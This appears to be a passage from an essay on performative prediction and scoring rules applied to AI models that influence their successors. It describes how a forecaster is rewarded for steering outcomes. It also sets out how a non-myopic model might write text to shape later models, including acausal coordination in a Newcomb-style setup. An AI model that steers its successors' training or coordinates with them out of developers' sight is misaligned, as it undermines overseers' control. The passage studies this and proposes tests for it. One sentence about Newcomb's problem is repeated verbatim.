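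A high forecast in this example is only partly self-fulfilling, because it raises the chance of success by too little to make the forecast true. If the model started at 90 per cent and kept replacing its forecast with the resulting probability, the forecast would fall to 82, then 75.6, and eventually settle near 50. Stories about AI might have a similarly limited effect on later models. The experiments on AI stories measured one round of training, so they don't show whether the influence would grow or fade over several generations.

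Some situations have more than one fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all be correct once published. How likely a run is could depend on the AI's first forecast, because repeated corrections would move the forecast towards 10 per cent from any starting point below 60, and towards 90 per cent from any starting point above it.

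One might hope to get the right forecast by rewarding accuracy. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. A standard example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. For the new game, the expected penalty is

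$$\underbrace{(p-f(p))^2}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{f(p)\,(1-f(p))}_{\text{unpredictability}} = 0.1 + 0.6\,p(1-p)$$

The forecast of 0.5 is correct, but it has the highest expected penalty of any forecast, 0.25. A forecast of 0 or 1 is off by ten percentage points, but its expected penalty is only 0.1 because it makes the outcome easier to predict. A forecaster who wants the best score should therefore announce either certain success or certain failure, which score equally well.

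Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are situations in which the only fixed point doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability. With two possible outcomes, a specially designed rule can keep the error as small as you like, but only by making accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

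Whether a model has such an incentive depends on how developers train it. A base model learns to predict text that people have already written, so its predictions can't change that text. Some methods improve a forecast while holding the outcome fixed, then repeat this with the new outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. Retraining a model on what people wrote in response to its predecessor roughly follows this procedure. By contrast, if developers published a model's forecasts and rewarded it for how accurate the forecasts turned out to be, they would be rewarding it for influencing the world.

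Hubinger and colleagues assume that a purely predictive model is "myopic", meaning it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and doesn't select early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model could still greatly affect its successors, but it wouldn't select its outputs to have that effect.

### Writing for a reader who will reason about you

A model that isn't myopic could choose its words by predicting how later models will react to them. This would mostly be ordinary foresight. People who write letters for their grandchildren to open also imagine their readers, and the letters affect those readers causally.

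An acausal element could remain if the older model's words depended on a prediction of what the newer model will choose. Suppose the older model can publish advice worth 5 to a newer model, but will publish it only if it predicts that the newer model will read the advice and then continue one of the older model's projects, which would leave the newer model worse off by 1. This is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which the older model is the predictor and the advice corresponds to the million dollars. CDT and EDT agents who already have the advice would therefore abandon the project.

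A UDT agent would compare policies instead. If the older model predicts correctly with probability $q$, a policy of continuing the project is worth $4q$ on average and a policy of abandoning it is worth $5(1-q)$. Continuing is better if $q$ exceeds 5/9, or about 56 per cent. This is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which the older model is the predictor and the advice corresponds to the million dollars.

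The older model bases its prediction on what it already knows, such as how developers are likely to train its successors. The advice still has to reach the newer model through training data or a prompt, so even here acausal reasoning affects only what the two models decide. The older model might also reason that one document will make little difference, but that many copies of itself are probably deciding whether to write similar ones.

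None of the experiments on AI stories tested for this kind of reasoning. The spiral manifestos address future models, but a chatbot can write one by imitating other manifestos or following its user's lead, without predicting what its successors will decide. Researchers could look for this reasoning by telling a model in some trials that its successors will return favours and in others that they won't, then checking whether what it writes for them differs.
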